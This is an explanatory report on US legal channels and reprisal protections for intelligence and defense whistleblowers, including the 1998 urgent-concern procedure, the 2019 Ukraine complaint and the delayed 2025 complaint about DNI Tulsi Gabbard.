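# Legal channels and reprisal protection for US intelligence and defense whistleblowers

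## Who can report wrongdoing in secret programs, and to whom

People who work in secret US government programs may lawfully report wrongdoing, but only to a short list of officials, mainly inspectors general (IGs), who audit an agency from within and investigate complaints about it, and the congressional committees that oversee intelligence. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024), a legislative history for the Congressional Research Service, describes an intelligence whistleblower as an employee or contractor of one of the 18 US intelligence organizations who discloses a reasonable belief that someone has broken a law, rule or regulation, grossly mismanaged a program, wasted resources, abused authority or put public health and safety in substantial danger. A food inspector at the Department of Agriculture can report such wrongdoing to a newspaper and still be legally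 protected, as long as no law makes the contents secret. But if an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, gave a reporter classified documents, the analyst would have no protection and could go to prison.

Congress created a channel for reporting wrongdoing in intelligence work years before it protected the people who used it. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 (ICWPA) set out a procedure for taking an "urgent concern", the statutory term for a serious problem in intelligence work, to the intelligence committees. Despite its title, as DeVine points out, it offered no specific protection against reprisal, meaning a harmful decision about a person's job or clearance because that person reported. A general ban followed in a 2010 act, and the first specific one came in October 2012, when President Obama signed Presidential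 Policy Directive 19 (PPD-19). Congress wrote that ban into statute in 2014 and extended it to contractors' employees in 2018. Even now, an employee can lose a career after a complaint reaches Congress, or stay safely in post without the complaint reaching anyone with the power to act on it.

### Why the recipient decides whether a disclosure is lawful

The executive branch classifies information by the harm its release could do. Executive Order 13526, which Obama signed in 2009, set three levels: Confidential for information whose release could damage national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. It also set three conditions for access. The government must find the person eligible, a decision usually called a security clearance. The person must sign a nondisclosure agreement. The person must also need the information for an official task (the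 "need to know"), so a Top Secret clearance alone gives access to very few Top Secret files.

Managers of a special access program restrict access further by keeping a separate access list and imposing extra security rules. Someone who has the right clearance but is not on the list may not be told what the program does or, in some cases, that it exists.

Whether a disclosure is lawful can therefore depend on who hears it. An engineer can report a fault in such a program to an investigator on the access list, but describing it to a colleague who has the same clearance and is not on the list is a security violation. Members of Congress do not go through clearance investigations, but need-to-know still matters in practice, so an employee's own senator may be the wrong person to tell.

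A nondisclosure agreement does not cancel the right to report wrongdoing. In agencies under the ordinary civil-service law (5 U.S.C. § 2302), officials may not enforce such an agreement unless it states that employees keep their existing rights to communicate with Congress and to report wrongdoing to an inspector general.

### Inspectors general and the intelligence committees

The modern IG dates from the Inspector General Act of 1978. An IG works inside an agency but reports to both its head and Congress. IGs can interview staff, examine records and recommend remedies, but the agency's head decides whether to adopt them. The Act also forbids an IG to name a complainant without consent, unless doing so becomes unavoidable during the investigation. As DeVine notes, this duty binds only the IG, not a journalist or member of Congress who learns the name.

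The large intelligence agencies have their own IGs. In 2010, Congress also created the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (ICIG) inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates the 18 intelligence agencies, and the ICIG covers all of them but does not command their IGs. An NSA employee can go to the NSA's IG or to the ICIG, and might prefer the ICIG if the complaint concerns the NSA's own leadership or a program that several agencies share.

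By law, the DNI may stop the ICIG from starting or finishing an investigation if the DNI decides this is necessary to protect vital national security interests. The DNI must then explain why to the intelligence committees within seven days, and the ICIG may send the committees comments on the explanation. According to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026), House lawmakers have proposed giving the ICIG law enforcement powers.

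The congressional intelligence committees are the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. For the most sensitive covert operations, the President may brief only the "Gang of Eight", which consists of the party leaders of both chambers and the top member from each party on each committee. An employee on such an operation therefore cannot assume that an ordinary committee member knows about it.

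Protection from reprisal can depend on which congressional committee receives the report. The reprisal statute for intelligence staff, *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* (50 U.S.C. § 3234), includes the two intelligence committees and their members in its list of recipients. The armed services committees are not on the list, although they oversee the Pentagon, to which several of the largest intelligence agencies belong. Under a separate clause, nothing in the section authorizes punishing an employee who "lawfully discloses information to Congress". This may help someone who went to another committee, but the clause is a rule for interpreting the section and offers weaker protection than if that committee were listed.

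ODNI's guidance page *Whistleblower Protection Laws* says that its employees who want to report wrongdoing to Congress should raise the matter with the ICIG first.

### Outside the 1989 Act

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 is the main protection for federal civil servants. It works through section 2302, which lists forbidden personnel practices and applies only to an "agency" as the section defines that word. The definition leaves out the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office, ODNI and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). The President may add any other unit whose principal function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, provided the decision comes before the personnel action in dispute. (The FBI is outside section 3234 as well; its staff have a statute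 of their own.)

Section 2302 gives no reason for the exclusion. The usual explanation is the need for secrecy. DeVine treats protecting classified information as an important difference between intelligence whistleblowers and others, and the ordinary remedy involves describing the case to an outside investigator, then a board, and perhaps a court.

DeVine describes the 1989 Act as covering people who work in an unclassified environment, but section 2302 is broader. It protects, for example, a civilian at an Army laboratory who takes classified information to an IG, the Office of Special Counsel or an official designated by the agency's head. It also protects some classified disclosures to Congress, if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified the information and it does not reveal intelligence sources and methods. Congress was evidently willing to let the ordinary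 system handle some secrets, and it set that system's limits by agency, regardless of how sensitive a particular secret is.

An intelligence employee with a reprisal claim under section 3234 cannot use the three institutions that handle such claims from other civil servants. The Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency, investigates the claims and can seek a remedy for the employee. The Merit Systems Protection Board hears the cases and can order an agency to reinstate someone with back pay. Federal appeals courts can review the board's decisions.

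Section 3234 requires the President to provide for enforcement that follows the civil-service procedures "to the fullest extent possible". In practice, Presidential Policy Directive 19 (PPD-19) supplies the procedure. The agency's own inspector general investigates and recommends a remedy, which the agency's head must consider carefully but may refuse. An employee who has exhausted that process can ask the Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG) to convene an external review panel of three inspectors general. The ICIG may decline, and the panel, if convened, can also only recommend a remedy.

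On paper, intelligence employees may report somewhat more than civil servants, because section 3234 protects reports of "mismanagement" while section 2302 requires "gross mismanagement". Since 2022, section 3234 has covered threats of reprisal as well as completed acts. Enforcement is weaker, because the agency accused of reprisal makes the final decision on the remedy.

Under a provision that Congress passed with the 2014 law, the bans on reprisal also do not apply if an agency dismisses the employee at the same time under certain summary powers. The DNI and the CIA Director each have such a power, which they can use when they judge a dismissal to be in the interest of the United States. The agency must notify the intelligence committees within 30 days, but the provision does not require their consent.

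### Four groups and their statutes

The rules depend on who employs the person, so two people at adjacent desks may fall under different ones. Section 3234(b) covers intelligence civilians, and section 2302 covers other Defense Department civilians. Section 1034 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Protected communications; prohibition of retaliatory personnel actions*, covers service members, even when the military assigns them to an intelligence agency.

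Section 3234(c) covers contractors' employees who work on intelligence contracts, and section 4701 of title 10 of the U.S. Code covers those who work on other defense contracts. Section 4701 applies to reports of such things as gross mismanagement of a Defense Department contract, gross waste of the department's funds and violations of law related to a contract.

| Group | Governing statute | Permitted recipients | Who investigates reprisal | Who decides in the end |
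|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence civilians | Title 50, section 3234(b) | Supervisors in the chain of command or responsible for the subject, up to the agency head; the agency's IG; the ICIG; the DNI; the intelligence committees and their members | The agency's IG, with possible review by an external panel | The agency head |
| Other Defense Department civilians | Title 5, section 2302(b)(8) | Unclassified and not barred by law: anyone. Classified: an IG, the Special Counsel or a designated official; Congress within limits | Office of Special Counsel | Merit Systems Protection Board, then federal appeals courts |
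| Service members | Title 10, section 1034 | Any member of Congress; an IG; the chain of command; Defense Department auditors, investigators and police; a court-martial; other designated recipients | A military service's IG or the Pentagon's IG, who must determine or approve the result | The secretary of the service, then the Secretary of Defense if the member appeals |
| Contractors' employees, intelligence contracts | Title 50, section 3234(c) | As for intelligence civilians, plus responsible supervisors and the head of the contractor | The section names nobody and leaves enforcement to the President | As the President provides |
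| Contractors' employees, other defense contracts | Title 10, section 4701 | A member or committee of Congress; an IG; the Government Accountability Office; contract overseers; law enforcement; a court or grand jury; the contractor's own compliance staff | The Pentagon's IG | The agency head, then a federal district court if the agency denies relief |

Congress last amended section 3234 in December 2024. The intelligence division of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025) has no section heading that mentions whistleblowers.

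An employee of a company that builds aircraft for the Air Force can eventually take a reprisal case to federal court, but a career CIA officer with a stronger case cannot do so under section 3234. Service members have the widest access to Congress because section 1034 forbids anyone to restrict them from communicating with any of its members. That freedom does not cover unlawful communications, so a sergeant with a classified complaint must still find a recipient who is allowed to hear it. Section 1034 also sets the most exact deadlines. An IG need not investigate an allegation that arrives more than a year after the service member learned of the personnel action, and the secretary of the service has 30 days from the IG's report to decide on a remedy.

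Many defense and intelligence jobs require a security clearance, so an agency can end a career by withdrawing it without formally firing anybody. The IGs' joint guidance, *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, directs federal employees who suspect this kind of reprisal to their own agency's IG under PPD-19. That includes civil servants who could take any other reprisal to the Office of Special Counsel. The Merit Systems Protection Board cannot help them with a clearance claim, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the board may not review the substance of a clearance decision. To defeat such a claim, the agency need only show that it more likely than not would have done the same without the disclosure, whereas in an ordinary civil-service case before the board it needs clear and convincing evidence.

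### What the protections leave out

None of the four groups is protected for giving classified information to the press. The press is not a permitted recipient of even unclassified information from intelligence staff and contractors' employees. Other Defense Department civilians can take a report that contains nothing secret to the press, because section 2302 does not restrict who may receive it.

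According to DeVine, protected disclosures also exclude disagreements about management and personal grievances, such as an analyst's complaint about a poor appraisal or a refused transfer. Since 2022, however, section 3234 has also forbidden reprisal for a lawful disclosure that someone makes while pursuing a grievance or an appeal, provided they do not unlawfully reveal classified information.

Disagreement over policy is the hardest exclusion to apply. The ICWPA's definition of an urgent concern excludes "a difference of opinion concerning public policy matters". Section 2302 is more precise, excluding communications about policy decisions that lawfully exercise an official's discretion, unless the employee reasonably believes that they are evidence of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An engineer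 who thinks a surveillance system is a poor use of money therefore has a policy view, but would have something to disclose if they reasonably believed that the system broke a rule on collecting Americans' messages. That belief can be mistaken and still meet the test in section 2302, which is whether a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts could reasonably reach the same conclusion.

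Official guidance sometimes confuses these categories. ODNI's page defines an urgent concern using the general list of reportable wrongdoing, which includes gross waste and danger to public health. The statute instead defines it as a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation or deficiency in an intelligence activity that is a matter of national security; a false statement to Congress or willful withholding of information from it; or reprisal for reporting an urgent concern. An employee who relied on ODNI's page could file a valid complaint under the wrong category.

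## The 1998 law on reporting to Congress and the 2019 Ukraine complaint

An intelligence employee who wants to report an urgent concern to Congress first reports it to an inspector general. The inspector general sends the complaint to the head of the agency, who sends it to the intelligence committees. Congress created this process in the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. It failed at the last step in 2019, when the acting director of national intelligence withheld a complaint about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. Congress added several parts of the current law to try to prevent this from happening again.

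### How a complaint reaches the committees

Three statutes set out the procedure in nearly the same words. *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community* (5 U.S.C. § 416, as copied on the PolicyRisk website) covers most agencies. *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (50 U.S.C. § 3033, also from PolicyRisk) covers complaints to the ICIG in paragraph (k)(5). *Inspector General for Agency* (50 U.S.C. § 3517) covers the CIA in paragraph (d)(5).

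Which IG receives the complaint depends on where the whistleblower works. People at the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office report to the Pentagon's IG, or to their own agency's IG as the Pentagon IG's designee. FBI staff report to the Justice Department's IG, and CIA staff to the CIA's. Employees of any intelligence agency or its contractors may choose the ICIG instead.

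The complaint must concern one of three things: a serious problem or violation in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity; a false statement to Congress, or willful withholding from it, about a material fact; or reprisal, threatened or carried out, for reporting an urgent concern. Suppose an NSA analyst finds that a collection program kept running after its legal authority expired, which is a violation of law. If a senior official then told a committee that the program had stopped, the false statement would be a separate urgent concern.

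| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the complaint to the responsible IG, if a designee received it first | The designee, such as the NSA's IG | 7 calendar days from receipt |
| Judge whether it appears credible, and send the complaint and the finding to the agency head | The responsible IG | 14 calendar days from the employee's confirmation that they intend to report to Congress |
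| Forward everything to the intelligence committees, with any comments | The agency head | 7 calendar days from receipt |
| Tell the employee about each action | The responsible IG | 3 days after the action |
| Give directions for contacting the committees securely, if the employee may go to them directly | The agency head, through the IG | No limit |

The NSA analyst's complaint could therefore take 28 days to reach Congress if every official used the full time, and longer if the analyst was slow to confirm. Until December 2024, the 14 days ran from the day the IG received the complaint. Under the present rule, the IG has no deadline when an employee only wants an internal investigation, but an employee who does not know about the confirmation may never start the 14-day period. Neither section 416 nor section 3033 requires the IG to ask for confirmation.

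The credibility test is light. The House Intelligence Committee wrote in its report on the bill, *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998* (1998), that IGs would have "only a limited ability" to judge the allegations. The committee's version gave them 60 days to do so, but Congress cut this to 14 in the final law.

A complaint that fails the test should still reach Congress. Since a 2001 amendment, the IG has had to send every complaint to the agency head along with the finding, and the agency head has had to forward whatever the IG sends. The original law had IGs send on only the complaints they found credible, and DeVine still describes the procedure that way.

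The employee may contact the committees directly if the IG does not find the complaint credible or does not transmit it accurately to the agency head. First, the employee must give the agency head, through the IG, a statement of the complaint and notice of the plan to contact the committees. The employee must then get and follow the agency head's directions on how to contact the committees securely. The wait for such directions became an issue in the 2025 complaint about DNI Tulsi Gabbard.

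The direct route does not open when an agency head receives a credible and accurate complaint but does not forward it to Congress. This looks like a drafting error, because the House committee explained the route as being open whenever a complaint was "not transmitted to Congress", but the text it drafted covered only failures by the IG. The complainant may in any case tell any member or staffer of the two committees that a complaint exists and when they filed it, though this permission does not cover the contents.

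### Who controls classified information

The complaint goes through the agency head because Congress and the Clinton administration could not agree on who controls classified information. Under an informal arrangement that had lasted for years, managers discouraged employees from approaching the committees directly but, as far as the House committee knew, did not punish those who did.

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the part of the Justice Department that gives legal opinions to the rest of the executive branch, upset that arrangement in November 1996. It had been asked for advice by a panel reviewing the case of a State Department official who had allegedly made unauthorized disclosures to a member of the House committee. OLC concluded that no act of Congress could entitle lower-ranking staff to give national security information to a member of Congress without official permission, because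 the Constitution gave the President "ultimate and unimpeded authority" over such information.

The Senate tried to overrule OLC by statute, passing a provision that directed the President to tell all executive branch employees they could lawfully disclose classified evidence of wrongdoing to an appropriate oversight committee or to their own representatives in Congress. The President threatened a veto, and Congress settled for a non-binding statement. In March 1998 the Senate passed a modified version as a separate bill, by 93 to 1, and the administration again threatened a veto.

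At the House committee's hearing that May, Randolph Moss of the Justice Department testified that only someone acting on the President's authority could decide to disclose classified information, even to Congress. Louis Fisher of the Congressional Research Service answered that the Constitution makes national security a shared responsibility. He found no evidence that its framers had meant the President's role as commander in chief to keep Congress from learning about wrongdoing in the agencies.

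Administration witnesses also had practical reasons for wanting to delay or edit some disclosures. The CIA's general counsel worried that a whistleblower might describe a covert action to committee members when the President had briefed only a few congressional leaders, or that a disclosure might alert a suspected spy. A State Department lawyer pointed to Henry Kissinger's secret negotiations with China, which a leak could have ruined.

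The committee rejected OLC's constitutional analysis "out of hand" but found the practical examples compelling, and the bill's history reflects both reactions. Porter Goss, the committee's chairman, introduced it with a "holdback" clause that let an agency head block a disclosure in exceptional circumstances, a version the Justice Department considered constitutional. Other witnesses called the clause a surrender of Congress's powers, and Goss removed it. Agency heads worried about a particular disclosure would instead have to raise it with the committee in person. The CIA had meanwhile adopted a similar reporting procedure in its own regulations, which kept its director's power to block disclosures.

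The House committee borrowed the rest of its approach from the Inspector General Act of 1978, under which an IG reports a serious problem to the agency head, who sends the report to Congress and may add comments. The Senate committee behind the 1978 law had deliberately avoided ruling on executive privilege, the President's claimed right to withhold certain communications from Congress, and left each claim to be contested when it arose. The House committee quoted the Senate committee's discussion of this at length as the basis of its own compromise. The ICWPA therefore plainly requires a complaint to be forwarded within seven days, but Congress passed it without settling whether a President can override that requirement.

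### No remedy for reprisal and no access to the courts

The word "protection" in the Act's title refers to the reporting channel. Existing laws already forbade reprisal for complaining to an IG, and the ICWPA referred to those bans without adding a way to enforce them. It did add reprisal as a category of urgent concern, so an employee who lost a post after reporting could file a second complaint, about the reprisal, which the agency head would also have to forward to Congress. The House committee saw value in this because an agency head could not delegate the duty to report the agency's own retaliation. But the Act did not assign anyone to decide the employee's case or give anyone the power to order the agency to restore the post.

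The omission seems to follow from how the committee understood the problem. Its staff had interviewed CIA officers in field stations and consulted psychologists at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The staff heard that employees feared reprisal and were also reluctant to "break ranks" by going outside their own agency. The officers wanted a recognized path through their own agency's IG. The committee concluded that such a path would by itself "reduce, if not eliminate" the fears that drove people to go around their managers. It also expected employees to be able to give notice and obtain security directions anonymously, though anonymity offers little protection when, say, only five people have access to a program.

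The Act also bars judicial review of any action the IG or agency head takes under the procedure, so a complainant cannot ask a judge to overturn a finding that the complaint is not credible. The House committee gave no reason for the bar, but a lawsuit could have led judges to decide the constitutional question that the two branches had just agreed to leave open. If an agency head refuses to forward a complaint, the pressure to forward it has to come from Congress and the public.

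### The complaint about the call with Ukraine

On July 25, 2019, President Trump spoke by phone with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. An intelligence employee later alleged that Trump had pressed Zelensky to investigate Joe Biden, then a presidential candidate, and Biden's son, in the hope of improving Trump's chances of reelection.

The complaint is dated August 12. On August 26, the last day of the 14-day period, ICIG Michael Atkinson wrote to the acting DNI, Joseph Maguire, that the complaint appeared credible and was an urgent concern. Maguire then had until September 2 to forward it.

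Instead, according to DeVine's account of Maguire's later testimony, Maguire asked the White House Counsel's Office whether executive privilege covered the call, and the office replied that it covered much of the complaint. ODNI also asked OLC whether the complaint met the definition of an urgent concern. OLC answered on September 3 that it did not, and that Maguire therefore had no duty to forward it. The public version of the opinion, the Justice Department's *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019), followed on September 24.

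Atkinson told Congress about the dispute in early September, without revealing what the complaint contained. He could do so because a separate provision of section 3033 requires the ICIG to notify the committees immediately when unable to resolve a difference with the DNI that affects the ICIG's duties. In a letter to the leaders of the House committee, he pointed out that withholding the complaint broke with past practice, in which the DNI had let complaints go to the committees even when the ICIG found that they were not urgent concerns.

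The complainant had no clear right to contact Congress directly. The law allowed this only if the inspector general did not find the complaint credible or did not transmit it accurately, and Atkinson had done both. Maguire forwarded the complaint 23 days late, on September 25, after the White House had released a record of the call. He told the House committee the next day that the circumstances were "unprecedented". The House impeached Trump in December 2019, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020.

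### The Justice Department's opinion and the reply to it

OLC relied on the definition then in force, which required the problem to relate to the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity within the DNI's responsibility and authority. OLC reasoned that the President is not a member of the intelligence community and that his conversation with a foreign leader is not an intelligence activity. Although an intelligence employee had reported the call, OLC wrote that the provision "does not cover every alleged violation of federal law or other abuse" that such an employee hears about. OLC instead referred the allegation to the Justice Department's Criminal Division as a possible breach of campaign finance law. The division found no breach and closed the matter that September.

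Atkinson had taken a wider view of the DNI's responsibilities. According to DeVine, Atkinson cited an executive order that directs the intelligence agencies to protect against foreign intelligence activities aimed at the United States, and another that treats foreign interference in elections as an extraordinary threat. He also noted that on July 19, six days before the call, ODNI had created a post to coordinate work on threats to elections. A request for a foreign government's help against a political rival was directly relevant to that work.

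OLC's reading of "intelligence activity" was easier to defend. Atkinson showed that the agencies had a duty to guard against foreign interference, but a call that might invite interference is not obviously part of the "operation" of their work. If it were, nearly anything the agencies monitor would count as an intelligence activity.

OLC's argument was weaker in assuming that the executive branch could apply the definition after the IG had done so. The statute required the IG to judge whether a complaint was credible and the DNI to forward what the IG transmitted. It did not provide for the DNI or the Justice Department to reject a complaint because it was not an urgent concern. In OLC's defense, the procedure applied only to urgent concerns, and the statute did not specify who decided what counted as one. But OLC's reading let agency heads stop a complaint by disputing that it was an urgent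 concern, which comes close to the holdback power that Goss had removed in 1998.

In October 2019, the inspectors general's joint body, the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, wrote to OLC asking it to withdraw or modify the opinion. The council objected that OLC had substituted its own judgment for the ICIG's, and warned that employees across the government would be less willing to report wrongdoing if they could not rely on an inspector general's decision. The Justice Department left the opinion in place.

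On April 3, 2020, Trump wrote to the intelligence committees that he was removing Atkinson and no longer had the fullest confidence in him. The next day he told reporters that Atkinson had done a terrible job in taking the complaint to Congress. The law required 30 days' notice of a removal, but Atkinson went on administrative leave immediately, so the notice period did not keep him at work while Congress considered the President's reasons.

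### What Congress repaired

The intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2022, enacted in March 2022, gave the IG who receives a complaint "sole authority" within the executive branch to determine whether it is an urgent concern. This closed the gap in the law that had let OLC intervene in 2019. OLC could still publish a contrary opinion about a similar complaint, but the statute would no longer allow a DNI to follow that opinion over the ICIG's finding.

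The amendment did not give anyone the power to make a DNI forward a complaint. The bar on judicial review remained, and a President could still claim executive privilege, which was the first obstacle Maguire had met.

The IG's sole authority can also work against a complainant. Complainants may go directly to the committees only if the IG does not find the complaint credible or does not transmit it accurately, so a complaint that the IG finds credible but not urgent may not qualify. DeVine reads the 1998 law as letting complainants inform the committees even when an agency decides the matter is not urgent, and the practice Atkinson described fits that reading, but no clause in the current text plainly provides for it.

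The act for fiscal 2023, which became law in December 2022, widened the definition itself. Under all three statutes, a problem no longer has to involve classified information. For complaints to the ICIG, the intelligence activity no longer has to fall within the DNI's responsibility and authority. It only has to be an activity "of the Federal Government", and the problem has to be a matter of national security.

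After the Ukraine case, the Congressional Research Service (2019) asked, among other questions, whether a complaint may concern someone outside the intelligence community, or conduct not clearly linked to an intelligence activity. The new definition does not limit whom a complaint may accuse, but the problem must still relate to the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity. OLC held that a presidential phone call could not meet this requirement, and it would also be hard to meet for some warnings about AI systems. If the 2019 case recurred, the complaint's progress would therefore depend more on the ICIG's sole authority than on the wider definition.

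Anyone who looks up section 416 may miss both changes. When Congress reorganized the Inspector General Act on December 27, 2022, it worked from the text as it stood in October 2021 and so left out the amendments of March and December 2022. The official U.S. Code text of the section, *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the intelligence community*, still has the phrase "involving classified information" in its definition, and the newer wording appears only in a note after the section. DeVine nonetheless treats the definition as substantively equal across the three statutes.

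Congress also responded to the way Atkinson left by amending the law in December 2022. A President who removes the ICIG must now give the committees "detailed and case-specific reasons" 30 days ahead. The President may not put the ICIG on leave during those 30 days without first determining that the ICIG's presence in the workplace poses a type of threat defined in civil-service law. These rules would have made it harder to send Atkinson home on the first day, but they do not let Congress block a removal.

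The December 2024 amendments also established that former employees can report urgent concerns from their time in the job, and that people who give an IG classified information they had no clearance or authority to see are making an authorized disclosure if they follow the security procedures. An engineer who accidentally learns of a special access program can therefore describe it to the IG without violating a nondisclosure agreement, but still may not take documents home.

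A complaint about the agency head can create a conflict of interest, but the agency head decides whether it does. Since 2014, an agency head who finds a conflict has had to return the complaint to the IG, who then sends it to the DNI and, for the Defense Department's agencies, to the Secretary of Defense as well. The CIA's section of the U.S. Code has a similar rule for its director, but section 3033 has none for the DNI. When a complaint to the ICIG accuses the DNI, the DNI must still forward it to Congress and, if the complainant wants to go there directly, issue the security directions.

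## The 2025 complaint about Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard

In 2025, an intelligence employee filed an urgent-concern complaint against the DNI, Tulsi Gabbard. Congressional leaders received it 257 days later, on February 2, 2026. The acting ICIG had finished her review within the 14 days the law allows. Most of the remaining time was spent waiting for security guidance, the DNI's directions on how to contact the intelligence committees securely. The DNI has no deadline for issuing this guidance, so Gabbard's office controlled when the complaint could reach Congress.

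### What the complaint alleged

The complaint is still secret, but ICIG Christopher Fox outlined it in a letter to the intelligence committees on February 2, 2026. CBS News obtained the letter and reported in *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* (2026) that the employee alleged someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report for political reasons. The employee also alleged that an intelligence agency's legal office had failed to report a potential crime to the Justice Department, also for political reasons.

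A senior intelligence official and the complainant's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, confirmed to CBS News that the report concerned an NSA intercept of a call in which two foreign nationals discussed a person close to President Trump (*DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*). Analysts could not tell whether the two were gossiping or deliberately spreading misinformation. Bakaj said his client alleges that Gabbard took a paper copy to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and told the NSA to send the details only to Gabbard instead of distributing them as usual. The more serious allegation is that she kept the intelligence from other agencies, since a DNI may brief the White House. Gabbard denies any wrongdoing.

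Accounts differ on whose lawyers the second allegation accuses. AP's *Gabbard's office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* identifies them as Gabbard's. Fox's letter refers only to the legal office of "the responsible IC element", which could be another agency. If AP is right, the complaint also accused the office that later handled the requests for security guidance.

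### From the first contact to delivery

The employee first approached the ICIG in mid-April 2025 with a one-page account, according to the nonprofit legal group Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), a letter to ODNI from Bakaj and his colleague Mark Zaid. The employee left out anything from a restricted program because they did not know who would read the page. Investigators then asked for the underlying evidence, and the employee completed the filing on May 21.

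On June 4, Tamara Johnson, the acting ICIG, decided that the allegations would amount to an urgent concern if true, but that she could not determine whether they appeared credible. Her decision made the direct route to the committees available. Johnson's office sent the decision to the employee on June 6. The same day, the employee gave notice that she wanted to use that route, and her counsel asked ODNI's acting general counsel for the security guidance.

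After receiving new evidence, Johnson wrote in a second memo, on June 9, that the first allegation did not appear credible and that she still could not assess the second. Fox later wrote that this memo had no legal effect on the employee's right to go to the committees. Johnson's office had three days to tell the employee about the memo, but the employee's lawyers say they learned of it only from Fox's letter, almost eight months later.

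Johnson's office closed the case administratively that month without investigating further, but it kept asking ODNI for the guidance at least monthly. Fox became ICIG in October and gained access to the complaint late that month. ODNI's new general counsel, Jack Dever, lacked the necessary clearance and could not read it until December 1. Three days later, he and Fox raised the matter with Gabbard, who said nobody had told her that the guidance was outstanding and promised to provide it as soon as possible. Later that day, Dever told Fox that the White House Counsel's Office would first review the complaint for a possible claim of executive privilege. The guidance arrived on January 30.

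Fox hand-delivered the complaint to Congress on the evening of February 2, his spokesperson told CBS News. *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026), a CNN report, instead puts the leaders' access on the following day. Several members of the Gang of Eight and their staff read the complaint and returned it. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, an advocacy group, credits front-page news stories with forcing the handover. The Wall Street Journal was the first to report the complaint's existence, on February 2, so the guidance came before the coverage, though ODNI may have known that a story was coming.

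| Stage | Legal limit | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson's first review, May 21 to June 4 | 14 days | 14 days |
| Forwarding by the DNI | 7 days from receiving the complaint from the ICIG | Congress received the complaint 243 days after Johnson's first finding |
| Guidance that let Fox deliver the complaint, June 6 to January 30 | None | 238 days |
| Guidance that would let the employee approach the committees | None | Still missing on February 24, after 263 days |
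| Whole process, from filing to delivery | 21 days if both limits apply | 257 days |

The seven-day limit may never have started. The ICIG is supposed to send the DNI every complaint, along with a finding on its credibility. But Johnson's office does not seem to have sent this one, since Gabbard has said she knew of it in June but first saw it in late January. The *Semiannual Report* (2026) of the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community includes a flowchart in which only complaints that appear credible go to the DNI and on to Congress. Other complainants have to ask for security guidance.

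If Johnson's office followed the same practice in June 2025, it directed the employee to a process with no deadline when the statute provided one with a one-week deadline. In the office's defense, Johnson had not made a credibility finding as of June 4, so she arguably had nothing to send. By June 9, however, she had made one on the first allegation.

### ODNI's reasons for the delay

Fox's letter gave ODNI's reasons as "complexity in the classification", a 43-day government shutdown and changes in ODNI's leadership.

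The complaint's classification did make it hard to deliver. Fox wrote that the intelligence report behind it was the most sensitive his office had ever received in an urgent-concern case, and that the agency the report came from would normally allow only oral briefings to the Gang of Eight. Only one earlier complaint, in 2020, had needed hand delivery, but that meant a method already existed, and Fox eventually used it. Bakaj told CBS News that someone could have phoned Congress to say a complaint was coming while officials worked out how to deliver it.

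The other reasons explain less of the delay. The shutdown began on October 1, when the request for guidance was already 117 days old. ODNI (2025) announced Dever's arrival on October 8, but an acting general counsel had received the ICIG's first request in June. According to Fox's letter, Gabbard said that the acting general counsel, Charles Newman, had never told her about the requirement. If that is true, she did not ignore the requests herself, but the failure was still in her own legal office.

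Gabbard has also said that she thought the matter was over once Johnson had found the claim against her not credible, and that she took "immediate action" when the ICIG's office told her otherwise in December. Fox's account of the December 4 meeting supports the first claim. The second is harder to reconcile with the timeline, because the guidance took another 57 days. The White House's privilege review took up some of that time, and the law sets no deadline for such a review either.

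### Whether the complaint was credible or urgent

After reading the complaint, Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said he agreed with Johnson and Fox that it was not credible. His Senate counterpart, Tom Cotton, called it an effort by the President's critics to undermine him. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Dever wrote to Bakaj that neither ICIG had ever found the allegations credible. Dever's statement was accurate, but it did not distinguish the allegation Johnson had rejected from the one she had been unable to assess before her office closed the case.

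Fox wrote that if the same matter came before him now, he would probably find that it was not an urgent concern. He argued that his office's decision to close the case in June without further investigation undercut the idea that it was urgent. This is a weak argument, because "urgent concern" is a legal category that depends on what a complaint alleges, and the office's inactivity is not evidence about that. But Fox treated Johnson's decision as binding, writing that he "must respect the lawful determination" of his predecessor. Because the ICIG now has sole authority over what is urgent, ODNI could not ask the Justice Department to overrule Johnson, as it had done with Atkinson in 2019.

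Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, said the complaint was so heavily redacted that he could not judge whether it was credible. The Republican chairmen had also read a redacted version. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, told CNN that he was still concerned about the complaint's contents and the delay.

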